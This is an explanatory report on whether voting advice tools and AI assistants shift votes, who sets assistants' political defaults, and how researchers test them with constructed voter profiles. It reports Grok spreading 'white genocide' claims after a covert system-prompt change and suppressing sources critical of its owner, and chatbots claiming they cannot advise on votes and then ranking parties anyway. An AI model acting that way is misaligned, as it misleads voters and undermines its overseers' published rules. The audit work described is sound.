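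A Cypriot experiment of the same type had a different result. Ioannidis (2025), in *The power of alignment*, studied 17,349 users of Choose4Cyprus, about 4% of the electorate, in the nine days before the parliamentary election of May 2021. Among people who had just seen a ranking of the parties, 74.1% said they would vote, compared with 63.3% of those who had not yet seen any results. They were also more open to alternatives, with 54.7% naming a party they would choose if they had a second vote, compared with 42.3%. But their actual voting intentions were no closer to their policy views, and they were no more likely to choose the party at the top of the ranking.

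The rise in turnout is only in what people said they intended to do, moments after seeing their results, and it conflicts with the Swiss official results. The finding on vote choice is harder to dismiss, but it has two limitations. It compares only people who named a party, and the advice changed how many did, so the two groups may no longer have been alike. And with about 5,200 people in each of the two largest groups, the study could have missed a shift of one or two points. The clearest sign that the advice had some influence is that people who had seen the ranking chose parties closer to their own views when given an imaginary second vote. Party loyalty may have kept them from changing their real vote.

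### Following voters to election day

The most informative test so far combines random invitation with almost complete compliance. *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, by Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues, reports an experiment on British adults recruited from an online panel before the general election of July 2024. Nine to thirteen days before the vote, the researchers sent a random half of about 3,350 participants to a tool called WhoGetsMyVote, which compares users with the parties on 25 statements. These participants had to enter a code to finish the survey and get paid, and the code appeared only after 30 seconds on the results page. Of this group, 99.7% completed the tool. The other half answered the same statements but saw no results. The researchers could therefore work out which party the tool would have ranked first for them and check how often they voted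 for that party without seeing the result.

| What participants reported | Extra support for the top-ranked party, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Voting intention, straight after use | +3.7 |
| Voting intention, about three days later | +3.0 |
| Vote cast | +1.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Vote cast, among people undecided beforehand | +6.7 |
| Party preferred, leaving tactical voting aside | +3.0 |

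These figures approximate uptake much better than an odds ratio for switching does. Suppose 40% of the comparison group vote for the party the tool would have ranked first, and 42% of users vote for the party it ranked first. If the advice drives nobody away from that party, uptake is 2%. If it drives some people away, uptake is a little higher than 2%.

The estimated 1.6-point effect on votes cast is uncertain, since the reported p-value of 0.14 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.5 to +3.7 points. The effect for undecided voters was statistically significant, but the estimate is even less precise because it rests on a smaller group. Voters who had already decided showed practically no change in how they voted. On those figures, undecided voters could account for the whole average effect if they made up about a quarter of the sample.

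British election rules probably reduced the effect, because voters in single-seat constituencies have a reason to reject the party that matches them best if it cannot win. About 14% of participants said they had voted tactically. When the researchers replaced those votes with the party each person would have preferred, the effect rose to 3 points and became statistically significant. The effect could be similar in countries with proportional elections, where most of the popular tools are, although a stated preference is weaker evidence than a vote because it has no consequences.

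Paid participants may also have read their results more carefully than ordinary users would. Germann and colleagues checked this with the public version of the same tool, where roughly 29,000 users rated the parties either before or after seeing their results. Seeing the advice raised the rating of the top-ranked party by about 0.3 points on the scale from 0 to 10, compared with 0.6 in the paid panel. Differences in age, education, political interest and prior voting intention explained little of this gap. The researchers' best explanation is that the paid participants paid closer attention or understood the results better.

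The British data also help to explain why earlier experiments often found no effect. When Germann and colleagues measured switching, as those experiments had, they found no effect either, even among undecided voters. The advice had led some people to change party and others to stay, and these effects roughly cancelled out. To see that support had moved towards the recommended party, the researchers had to know which party that was for each person.

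### How long the effect lasts

Most of the change in the British panel faded quickly. Participants rated their top-ranked party 0.6 points higher straight after using the tool, 0.4 points higher after three days and 0.2 points higher after the election. They still saw that party as closer to them on policy than the comparison group did, but that difference also shrank to about a third of its original size.

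Andı, Çarkoğlu and Banducci (2023), in *Closing the information gap in competitive authoritarian regimes?*, found the same pattern in Istanbul. They interviewed a representative sample of adults face to face before and after the 2019 local elections and showed a random half where they stood on a two-dimensional map of the candidates. Seeing the map changed which candidate people chose, mainly among centrist voters, but the effect was gone within two months. The University of Exeter suggests in its summary of the research, *Influence of voting advice web tools is limited during elections*, that even a short-lived effect could help challengers in a very close race.

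A study of younger voters, by contrast, found effects that lasted for months. Jacobs, Matthieu and Walgrave, in *Do Vote Advice Applications Affect the Party Vote of Young People?*, followed 791 young people in Flanders through four rounds of interviews around the 2024 elections. Two real tools moved them towards parties they agreed with and away from parties they did not. People choosing a party for the first time have fewer habits to return to, which may explain the difference. The sample is small, and the study appeared as a conference paper.

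Advice can affect an election result only if its effect lasts until the vote. People who consult a tool on the eve of an election have less time to forget the advice than the British participants, who used the tool at least nine days before voting. For these late users, the effect on the British participants' voting intentions after three days (+3.0 points) may be a better guide than the effect on their reported votes (+1.6). But intentions also tend to move more easily than votes, so the comparison is not exact.

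Because ballots are secret, all of these studies rely on what people say about their votes. Some people misremember, or claim to have voted when they have not. A participant who remembers the recommendation might report a vote that fits it, which would exaggerate the effect even in a randomised experiment. Only official results avoid this problem.

### What official results show

Benesch and colleagues used such results from 135 elections in 23 Swiss cantons between 1995 and 2018. Smartvote covered 5 cantonal elections from 2003 to 2006 and 19 from 2015 to 2018. The researchers compared changes in voting in cantons that had just introduced the tool with changes over the same years in cantons that had not. This accounts for permanent differences between cantons and for national trends. It can fail if the cantons that adopted smartvote were already changing differently, so the researchers allowed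 each canton its own trend and checked for differences before the tool arrived. They found such a difference only in the practice of giving the same candidate two votes.

Swiss voters can alter a party's list by crossing out names and writing in candidates from other parties. Where smartvote became available, the share of votes for these outside candidates rose by about 2.5 percentage points, against an average of 21% across all the elections. The result is only marginally significant, and a stricter method gave a larger but less certain estimate. Smartvote issued recommendations equal to about 16% to 18% of the number of voters. If its users accounted for the whole increase, they moved roughly one in seven of their votes, which is far more than any experiment suggests. Given the margin of error, the true figure could be much lower, but the ballot makes such changes easy, because a Swiss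 voter in a ten-seat district has ten votes and can give one to another party without abandoning her own.

No party's vote share changed detectably. The estimates for the four largest parties ranged from −1.3 to +0.3 points, and none was statistically significant.

### Why party totals barely move

Individual votes can change while party totals stay the same, because the changes can offset each other. Suppose advice changes the votes of 3,000 out of 100,000 users. If 600 of them switch to the liberals and 580 switch away, the party gains only 20 votes, although 1,180 people have moved to or from it. Something like this seems to have happened in Switzerland. The liberal FDP gained 2.3 points in votes that people added to other parties' lists, while its votes from unaltered lists fell by 4.3 points. The party's total hardly changed, so many people who altered their lists must still have voted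 mostly for FDP candidates. In survey data, the exchanges between the four main parties also largely cancelled out, and smartvote users were somewhat more likely to add candidates from smaller parties.

The changes are also too small to detect in party vote shares. If a sixth of voters use a tool and 3% of them change their vote because of it, half a percent of all votes change, and the net shift between parties is smaller if some changes cancel out. The Swiss estimates of party shares have standard errors of about 0.4 to 1.1 points, so they rule out a large gain for any party but could not detect a shift this small.

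The changes cancel out only if the advice moves about as many voters to each party as away from it. Frese and colleagues found that EuroMPmatch did not increase support for any political camp, which is consistent with this explanation. A tool that recommended one party far more often than people already voted for it would bring that party more gains than losses, even if users were no easier to persuade. The stable totals are therefore evidence about how balanced these tools' advice is, but they provide little evidence about how many people would follow unbalanced advice.

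### Who changes their vote

Prior commitment affects whether a tool changes someone's vote more than anything else the experiments have measured. In Britain in 2024, the tool changed the votes of undecided people but had almost no effect on the others. In two of the six experiments from 2019, in Spain and in the British general election, undecided users also adjusted their party ratings more than other users did. People with little interest in politics adjusted their ratings more than others in Greece and in the British general election. In the remaining experiments, the differences were too small or too uncertain to count as evidence.

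Age and education are less reliable predictors of a tool's influence. None of the 2019 experiments found a stronger effect on younger users. In the 2024 panel, younger and less educated participants changed their views of the parties more, but not their votes. Garzia and colleagues describe a German study of the 2021 election in which switching depended on whether users learned something new about the parties, and not directly on their education. In the 2024 panel, people who already identified with a party adjusted their ratings as much as anyone else, so loyalty does not stop people from changing their views of the parties, though it may stop them from changing their votes.

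The effect also depends on the advice itself. The young Flemish voters responded more when a result surprised them, when it showed a close match and when it separated the parties clearly. In EuroMPmatch, first place had a particularly strong effect when the top two parties came from different ideological camps, perhaps because voters choosing between two similar parties have little reason to care which ranks first.

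These patterns complicate any forecast based on an average. The people most likely to follow advice, such as undecided voters and those with little interest in politics, include many who seldom use a VAA. If a tool reached more of them, its users could become more likely on average to follow its advice, even though each kind of voter responded exactly as before.

### A range for uptake

A reasonable range for the uptake of VAA advice is 1% to 5% of users, with 2% as a central estimate.

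The central figure starts from the 1.6-point effect on reported British votes, the only estimate that combines random assignment, known advice and a vote in a national election. The effect might be closer to 3 points in a proportional system, where fewer people vote tactically. But users of the public tool changed their ratings only about half as much as the paid panel did. Halving both figures gives 0.8 to 1.5 points, so the low end of the range is about 1%. The high end allows for people who use the tool shortly before voting, campaigns with many undecided voters, and the upper part of the 2 to 6 point effect of first place in EuroMPmatch.

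For undecided voters alone, 3% to 7% is more plausible. The upper figure is the British estimate, and the lower is about half that, assuming ordinary users are less attentive than paid participants. For people who have already decided, uptake is probably close to zero.

The range is a judgement, not a confidence interval. The effect on the average user could be zero, since the British interval includes zero and the Cypriot experiment found no movement towards the top-ranked party. The effect could exceed 5% among voters with weak loyalties, as the young Flemish voters may have. The odds ratio of 1.44 does not support a higher figure, because it measures switching to any party and comes mostly from studies without random assignment. The range covers tools that show a ranking and leave the user to think about it, not chatbots, which can answer objections and keep arguing.

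About 3,260 people completed the British survey after the election, and halving the statistical uncertainty would take about four times as many, or 13,000. Running the experiment in a country with proportional elections would show how much of the difference between 1.6 and 3 points is due to tactical voting.

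## Finding out who sets an assistant's political defaults

The makers of a VAA can change its advice only by changing a statement, a party's answer or the scoring rule, and anyone can look up all three in a tool like the Wahl-O-Mat. There are more ways to change an assistant's advice, and most of them are hidden.

Suppose the German voter who wants a higher minimum wage and less immigration asks an assistant who to vote for. At least seven layers shape the reply. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

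| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The company and, indirectly, anyone who publishes a lot of text | Months | Very little |
| Training on preferred answers | The company and the people or models that rate answers | Weeks to months | Short notes on each new version |
| Written behaviour rules | The company | Days to rewrite, longer to train in | The full text, if the company publishes it |
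| System prompt | Staff with access, and developers of other apps that use the model | Minutes | The text at some companies, nothing at others |
| Web search | The company, the search provider and the websites | Hours to days | Links to sources, but not why they ranked highly |
| Memory | The user supplies it, and the company decides how to use it | Every conversation | Only the user's own, and often only part of it |
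| Banners and other product features | The company and its partners | Days | Whatever appears on screen |

### What the model learns in training

Parties that are discussed often in newspapers and online forums also appear more often in training data. Atkinson and Saproza offer this as one possible explanation for why Gemini recommended the AfD so often. Correcting such an imbalance at its source usually means training a new model.

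People or other models then compare possible replies, and the company trains the model to give the preferred kind more often. If the raters reward replies that compare parties without choosing one, the German voter will probably get a comparison. She is more likely to get the name of a party if they reward short, decisive replies, even if none of them was thinking about elections. Anthropic uses this stage to make Claude politically even-handed, according to its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). It rewards replies that reflect a chosen set of values and traits, a method it calls character training.

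Companies revise their models often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two updates to ChatGPT's GPT-5.3 Instant within two weeks in March 2026, with comments on accuracy, tone and phrasing. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of another model less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring tools detected an increase in flagged content. The public can learn from notes like these that a model has changed, but not whether it now recommends a different party.

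Companies also write rules for how a model should behave and train it to follow them. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its rulebook, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), directly in training to create example data and rank responses. Such rules can affect answers before the public knows about them. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. According to Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, Amanda Askell of Anthropic quickly confirmed that the company had used the document in training, and Anthropic published the full constitution in January 2026.

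OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI usually describes the behaviour it wants up to three months ahead, so it may publish a rule before ChatGPT follows it.

### What the company adds around the model

The company places standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the voter's question. It can change them without retraining the model, and the change can take effect almost at once. In January 2026 OpenAI changed the system prompt to make ChatGPT's default personality more conversational, and it could change how ChatGPT handles voting questions in the same way.

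In May 2025 xAI and Anthropic were among the few major companies that published their system prompts, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should keep the exact wording of its instructions private by default. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. Outsiders cannot check that promise by reading the messages, so they have to test ChatGPT's answers.

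A company other than the one that trained the model may set the default. Developers who build apps on OpenAI's models can add instructions, including political ones. In one Model Spec example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model should do so. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A voter who uses an election chatbot from a small start-up may therefore depend on that start-up's defaults as well as OpenAI's.

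If the assistant searches the web, its answer also depends on which pages it finds. Anthropic tested how often Claude searched, using more than 600 questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. It reported that Claude Opus 4.7 searched in 92% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 95%. In the rest, they answered from what they had learned in training, which may leave out a candidate who entered the race after that training.

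Memory lets ChatGPT draw on what the voter has said before. OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can override, so remembering that a voter likes the Greens should not by itself make ChatGPT favour them. But the Model Spec covers only the model, and OpenAI lists memory among the product features it does not cover. Tests on real accounts are needed to find out whether memory changes the advice in practice.

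Election banners are the easiest layer to see. In the United States, Claude directs people who ask about registration or polling places to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. ChatGPT shows similar information from Democracy Works, the organisation behind TurboVote, and displays live vote counts from the Associated Press. These features help people vote without suggesting a party, although a company could use the same banners to send people to a voting advice application.

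Two people can also get answers from different models on the same day. From March 2026, paying ChatGPT users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking could get a smaller model instead, according to OpenAI. A test of the larger model would not cover the smaller model's answers.

### What the companies' rules require

After the November 2024 US election, OpenAI confirmed that it had tried to keep ChatGPT from recommending candidates, "even when asked explicitly". Its current election policy, *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, last updated on October 20, 2026, does not repeat that statement. OpenAI now says it monitors bias to keep ChatGPT's responses "politically neutral". It bans political advertising on its platform and the use of its products for mass campaign messages. It refers readers to the Model Spec for how ChatGPT should discuss politics.

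OpenAI's Model Spec of October 27, 2025 forbids the assistant to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". If a user asks whether the assistant prefers the current or the former president, it should reply that it has no personal political beliefs and tries not to pick sides. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026, but its release notes mention no change to the political rules.

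The 2024 statement and the Model Spec differ on what happens when a voter insists. Under the Spec, objectivity is a default that users can override, so a voter who writes "don't give me both sides, just name a party" might override it. The 2024 statement covered exactly this case. In another example in the Spec, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the model flips an imaginary coin. This avoids taking a position, but it would be useless as voting advice because it ignores what the voter wants.

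One OpenAI rule, which users cannot override, bars the model from tailoring persuasion to a particular person. In OpenAI's example, a 41-year-old father of two is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him general arguments for Candidate Y, but not arguments built around his circumstances. Otherwise, OpenAI explains, anyone could obtain targeted propaganda by pretending to be its target.

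These rules don't clearly cover voting advice. Matching a voter's views with party positions is personalized, as in a voting advice application (VAA), but it is not necessarily persuasion. ChatGPT could compare the parties or name the closest match and arguably still follow the Spec. The absence of the 2024 sentence therefore does not prove that ChatGPT now recommends candidates. OpenAI may have dropped the restriction or kept it in unpublished instructions.

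In its April 2026 update, Anthropic cites a principle from Claude's constitution that Claude should treat political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor", and says answers should help people reach their own conclusions. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* that by November 2025 Anthropic had also rewritten Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric. The prompt asked Claude to pass the "Ideological Turing Test" by explaining a view so well that its supporters would recognise it as their own.

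The April update does not settle whether Claude may name a party when a voter asks. Equal treatment of viewpoints also does not guarantee balanced recommendations, because an assistant could describe every party fairly and still suggest the same one in most conversations.

Google has changed its policy at least once, in 2024, when it restricted the election questions that its Gemini app would answer. In Atkinson and Saproza's test two years later, the Gemini 3 Flash model picked parties for thousands of German voters. The restriction may still have been in place, because an app can block questions that its underlying model would answer.

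The instructions xAI published in May 2025 described Grok as "extremely skeptical". This description affects how Grok treats sources but gives little guidance on whether to recommend a candidate.

"Neutral" can also mean different things. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives a working definition of bias, though an October 2025 article, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objected that it never defines the term. According to the article, the study mainly targets habits of conversation, such as voicing personal opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language and covering only one side. A model could avoid all of these and still have a large political tilt. Companies' scores on their own neutrality tests are therefore weak evidence of which parties their assistants recommend.

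### How Grok's instructions changed in 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to users on X. For several hours, the bot brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Users noticed, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

xAI responded publicly two days later. It called the change an "unauthorized modification" and said that whoever made it had got around the company's review process, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). It did not name the person. The company promised stricter checks on employees' changes, a team to watch for problems around the clock, and publication of Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

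Grok said its instructions told it to accept the genocide story as real. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns against relying on this claim, because language models often make things up. The sudden change in Grok's answers, together with the company's admission, is stronger evidence.

In an earlier case, in February 2025, Grok briefly left out sources that accused Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change that time too, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in July the company undid another set of prompt changes after Grok posted racist responses.

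The May change was easy to spot because the answers had nothing to do with the questions. If it had raised one party's share of recommendations from 20% to 25%, each reply would have looked normal, and no single user could have noticed the shift, since each sees only a few answers.

Someone trying to influence an election would gain the most from making such a change just before the vote. If the effect of an assistant's advice fades as quickly as a VAA's did in Britain, the effect of a change on the last day would fade the least before people voted. Outsiders would also have the least time to find it.

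Publishing prompts makes secret changes harder, but outsiders have to trust that the published text is the one in use. Published prompts also don't show changes made in training.

### Governments as default-setters

A government can influence defaults through what it buys. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that limits federal agencies to buying language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

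On December 11, 2025, the president's budget director issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which explains how agencies should apply the order. It requires new contracts to include the two principles and gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must request basic documents about each model and a way for users to report violations. They may also request system prompts, bias test results, and details of any changes made to comply with another government's rules. Federal buyers can therefore ask for information that voters using the same model may be unable to get.

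If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the order then requires the vendor to pay for removing the system. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

These rules do not apply to the public's use of assistants. They could still affect voters, because a company may find it cheaper to train one model for all its customers than to maintain a separate version for the government. In that case, terms written for American agencies could influence the answers given to voters in Germany or Brazil. So far there is no evidence that the order has changed how often any assistant recommends a party.

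Supporters argue that the government should not pay for tools with hidden political aims. The order cites a case in which an attempt to promote diversity led an image model to show historical figures as the wrong race or sex. The guidance is also milder than the order's title suggests. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compares it to how the government would handle high-risk contracts and notes that the word "woke" appears only where the guidance cites the order's name.

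Critics object that the order itself is not neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology it opposes, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said DEI was the order's main target, according to Axios. The order also sets no measurable standard for neutrality, so a company that fears losing a contract has a reason to avoid any answer officials might dislike. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises vendors to review the new clauses carefully to reduce the risk of termination (*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025).

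The disclosure rules would be useful under any administration. The vague standard is the bigger risk, because officials can enforce it selectively. The critics' case would be much stronger if agencies challenged models only for leaning left, even though independent tests found some that leaned right.

### Telling error, choice and pressure apart

A ten-point tilt could come from an unintended error, a deliberate choice inside the company or pressure from outside. The recommendations might look the same in each case, so finding the cause takes other evidence.

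A tilt is more likely to be an error if it contradicts the company's published rules, first appears with a new model, and goes away once someone reports it. OpenAI says it publishes the Model Spec partly so that readers can tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". It also acknowledges that training can accidentally teach a model to break the rules. Mistakes can last for weeks. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened ChatGPT's thinking time on some settings and accidentally shortened it on another, which it says it restored on February 4. A political tilt would probably be harder to find than a wrong setting.

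The best evidence of a deliberate choice is inside the company, in records of who approved a prompt change, instructions to raters, and test results that managers saw before release. A company that learns its assistant favours one party and leaves it that way has also made a choice, even if the tilt began as an error.

A company's political ties are weaker evidence. OpenAI states in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it has given no money to candidates, campaigns or super PACs (American groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections). This removes one possible sign of a motive, but a company can prefer a party without donating to it.

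The Grok case shows why it may be too broad to say that "the company" sets an assistant's defaults. If xAI's account is right, one unnamed person deliberately changed the prompt against company policy, and so set the defaults for everyone who used the bot for a few hours.

Timing alone can lead people to suspect outside pressure. Anthropic published its work on even-handedness in November 2025, four months after the executive order. Roytburg at first misdescribed when and why that work had begun, and a correction explained that the training dated from early 2024. OpenAI, by contrast, removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper in January 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025). A spokesperson said the aim was to streamline the document and that other OpenAI documents still called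 for objectivity.

Letters, contract terms and records of meetings with officials would be better evidence of pressure. Researchers could also compare companies. If assistants from federal contractors changed after December 2025 and others did not, the purchasing rules would be a plausible cause. This comparison is difficult because most large American AI companies have some interest in selling to the government.

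Regular testing would help with all three explanations because it can show when an assistant's answers changed. From July to November 2024, researchers sent more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models nearly every day and collected over 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. A record like this lets researchers check whether a shift followed a new model, a prompt change or a demand from officials, but the testing has to start before the change happens. OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026 and moved existing conversations to newer models, so nobody can now ask that version of ChatGPT who to vote for.

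## Testing assistants with constructed voter profiles

Companies reveal little about how their assistants choose a party, so outsiders have to ask the assistants and count the answers. Researchers usually do this with constructed profiles, which describe made-up voters with specified policy views. They give each profile to an assistant, ask which party the voter should choose, and compare the answer with the party that best fits the profile.

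### How to run a profile test

A researcher begins by choosing an election and a benchmark, the rule that decides which party is the right answer for each profile. The benchmark could compare each profile with the parties' own answers to a voting advice application (VAA), or it could be a proximity model with party positions from an expert survey. She should choose it before querying the assistant. Otherwise she could try several benchmarks and report the one that makes the assistant look most biased.

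The tester then writes the profiles. The simplest method is to copy one party's answers to a voting advice application (VAA), so that the profile agrees with that party on everything. Hardly anyone could then dispute which party is the best match, and a wrong answer is hard to excuse. But few real voters agree with one party on every issue, and an assistant that correctly matches a profile copied from the Greens may still give poor advice to someone with mixed views. Answers from a voter survey make more realistic profiles, but the best match then depends on the scoring rule, and reasonable rules often give different results.

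The wording of the question can also change the result. "Which party should I vote for?" and "How well does each party match my views, in percent?" can produce different winners, and so can the order of the statements. If the researcher always puts immigration first, an assistant that gives extra weight to the first issue will seem to favour parties that talk about immigration. She therefore varies the wording and the order. She also starts a new conversation for each profile so that one voter's views do not affect the advice to the next, although this removes the memory that a real user's account would contain. She should record the date, the model version and whether the assistant searched the web, because the company may replace the model within weeks.

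Each question needs repeating, since assistants generate their wording partly at random. Even after 10 repetitions, a lot of uncertainty remains. If an assistant picks the right party in 7 of 10 runs, its true hit rate could be from about 40% to 89%, and 10 hits out of 10 are still compatible with a true rate of 70%. Repeating the same profile shows how consistent the advice to one voter is. New profiles are more useful than extra repetitions for estimating a party's overall share of recommendations, because an odd result may be peculiar to one profile.

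Finally, she counts the hits, misses and refusals, and notes which party each miss went to.

### From misses to tilt

A party's share of the recommendations means little without a benchmark. If an assistant recommends the Greens in 25% of runs, it may be favouring them, or a quarter of the profiles may match the Greens' positions.

The mix of profiles also affects the measured tilt. Suppose parties A and B have similar programmes and C's is very different. The assistant always recommends the right party to voters who match A or C, but it recommends A to 60% of voters who match B. The same assistant can then show a small or large tilt toward A, depending on how many of the profiles match B.

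| | Equal numbers of profiles | Profiles weighted like an electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Best match is A | 33% | 40% |
| Best match is B | 33% | 5% |
| Best match is C | 33% | 55% |
| Assistant recommends A | 53% | 43% |
| A's tilt | +20 points | +3 points |

In general, the tilt of party j is

tilt of j = Σₖ≠ⱼ vₖ × mₖⱼ − vⱼ × (1 − mⱼⱼ)

where vₖ is the share of voters whose best match is party k, and mₖⱼ is the share of those voters to whom the assistant recommends party j. The first part adds up the recommendations that j gains from other parties' voters, and the second subtracts those it loses among its own. For party A in the weighted column, this gives 0.05 × 0.6 − 0 = 0.03, or 3 points.

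Using the same number of voter profiles for each party helps show which parties an assistant overlooks, since even tiny parties are tested as thoroughly as large ones. But it exaggerates how much the overlooked parties' rivals would gain in an election. Estimating votes requires weighting the profiles by how common each kind of voter is among people who ask the assistant for voting advice.

### Four assistants before the Dutch election

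The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ran a large test of this kind before the parliamentary election of October 29, 2025. According to its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), it used statements from two voting tools, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, to build voter profiles that resembled particular parties. It then asked four assistants to name the three best parties for each profile and checked whether the advice matched the party that the profile resembled.

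Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, identify the assistants as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. They report 200 profiles per party, while Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports 1,500 in total. With 15 parties in parliament, 200 each would make 3,000, so Al Jazeera's figure may include profiles from only one of the two voting tools.

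*AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in the advice in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one assistant. If all four assistants answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 48%. The liberal parties D66 and VVD came first much less often. The farmers' party BBB, the Christian democratic CDA, the Calvinist SGP and the left-leaning DENK almost never came first, even when a profile exactly matched their views.

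DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives separate figures for the two leading parties, enough to calculate a rough tilt for each. The calculation in the middle column assumes that each of the 15 parties had the same number of profiles, so perfect advice would have put each party first in about 7% of cases.

| Party | Share of first places | Tilt against equal profiles | Tilt against votes cast |
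|---|---|---|---|
| PVV | 30% | +23 points | +13 points |
| GroenLinks-PvdA | 25% | +18 points | +12 points |

Both parties do well by either standard, but the tilt toward the PVV is almost twice as large when measured against equal profiles as when measured against the votes. Neither figure measures the tilt that Dutch voters experienced, because the profiles did not represent the electorate and people's votes depend on more than policy.

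Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a "vacuum cleaner effect", in which one party on each side draws most of the voters in its part of the political landscape. It concludes that the assistants present a more polarised and more simplistic version of Dutch politics. The evidence is stronger for "simplistic" than for "polarised", because the assistants seem to have favoured one well-known party on each side more than they favoured extreme parties. GroenLinks-PvdA was one of the largest parties in the country, and the assistants hardly ever put the SGP first, although it is far from the political centre.

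The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports the same pattern in Denmark, where assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini tend to favour certain parties when people ask who to vote for.

The Dutch election results differed from the assistants' advice. D66 came first with 16.9% of the vote and rose from 9 seats to 26. The CDA, which the assistants almost never put first, rose from 5 seats to 18. The PVV won 16.7% of the vote and fell from 37 seats to 26, while GroenLinks-PvdA won 12.8% and fell from 25 seats to 20.

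Comparing the advice with the election result cannot show whether the advice changed votes. The PVV lost seats, but it might have lost more if no voter had asked an assistant. A close match between advice and result would not have proved influence either, because forecasts before the vote had the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA winning the most seats. An assistant that merely favoured the parties leading the polls could have matched such a result without changing any votes.

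### Ten runs per profile in Hungary

Liberties, a European civil liberties organisation, ran a smaller test with repeated questions during the 2026 Hungarian election campaign. It used statements from the Hungarian voting tool Voksmonitor to write five sets of views, each matching one of the five parties in the race. According to Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, the researchers gave these sets to ChatGPT and Gemini and asked, in separate questions, which party the user should vote for and what percentage match each party was. They asked each chatbot both questions ten times for every set of views, which produced 200 answers.

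Both assistants often failed to pick the matching party. They usually recognised the profile of Fidesz, the governing party, but often matched the profile of the opposition party Tisza to another party or left Tisza out. Tisza went on to win the election with a two-thirds majority. One likely reason for the difference is that Fidesz had governed since 2010, while Tisza became a major party only in 2024, so the models had far less text about it to learn from. An assistant that searches the web could make up for this, but only if it finds and uses pages on the party's positions.

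The test used only one profile per party, so it can't fully separate the effect of the party from the effect of the profile. Perhaps the assistants would have recognised Tisza more often if the researchers had chosen other Voksmonitor statements. Testing several different profiles for each party would help, but the ten repetitions do not, because they all use the same views.

The repetitions do show that the advice was unstable. Identical questions sometimes produced very different percentages for the same party, and even different lists of parties. Unless an assistant applies a fixed formula, as a VAA does, its "78% match" is generated text like the rest of the reply. Two voters with identical views could therefore see different parties at the top and have no way of noticing.

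Both assistants often began by saying that they could not tell people how to vote or calculate an exact match, then ranked the parties or suggested the best option anyway. Simon worries that this careful opening makes the advice that follows seem more trustworthy. Researchers who use a program that checks only the first sentence of each reply would also miscount these answers as refusals. The Dutch authority likewise found that the measures companies had announced to stop their assistants from giving voting advice often did not work.

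The answers also contained almost nothing about coalitions, local candidates or tactical voting. These matter in Hungary, where voters elect more than half of the members of parliament in single-member districts. VAAs mostly leave out these topics too, but an assistant could ask a voter where she lives and explain which candidates have a chance of winning there.

### Gemini and 6,022 German voters

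Profiles that copy a party's views show whether an assistant recognises the party, but not how it treats the mixed views of real voters. The German test by Atkinson and Saproza shows the latter, because its 6,022 profiles came from a voter survey. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 on taxes, immigration and climate, and rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these answers to Gemini 3 Flash in tables of 20 people and told it to fill in one party per person, without comment.

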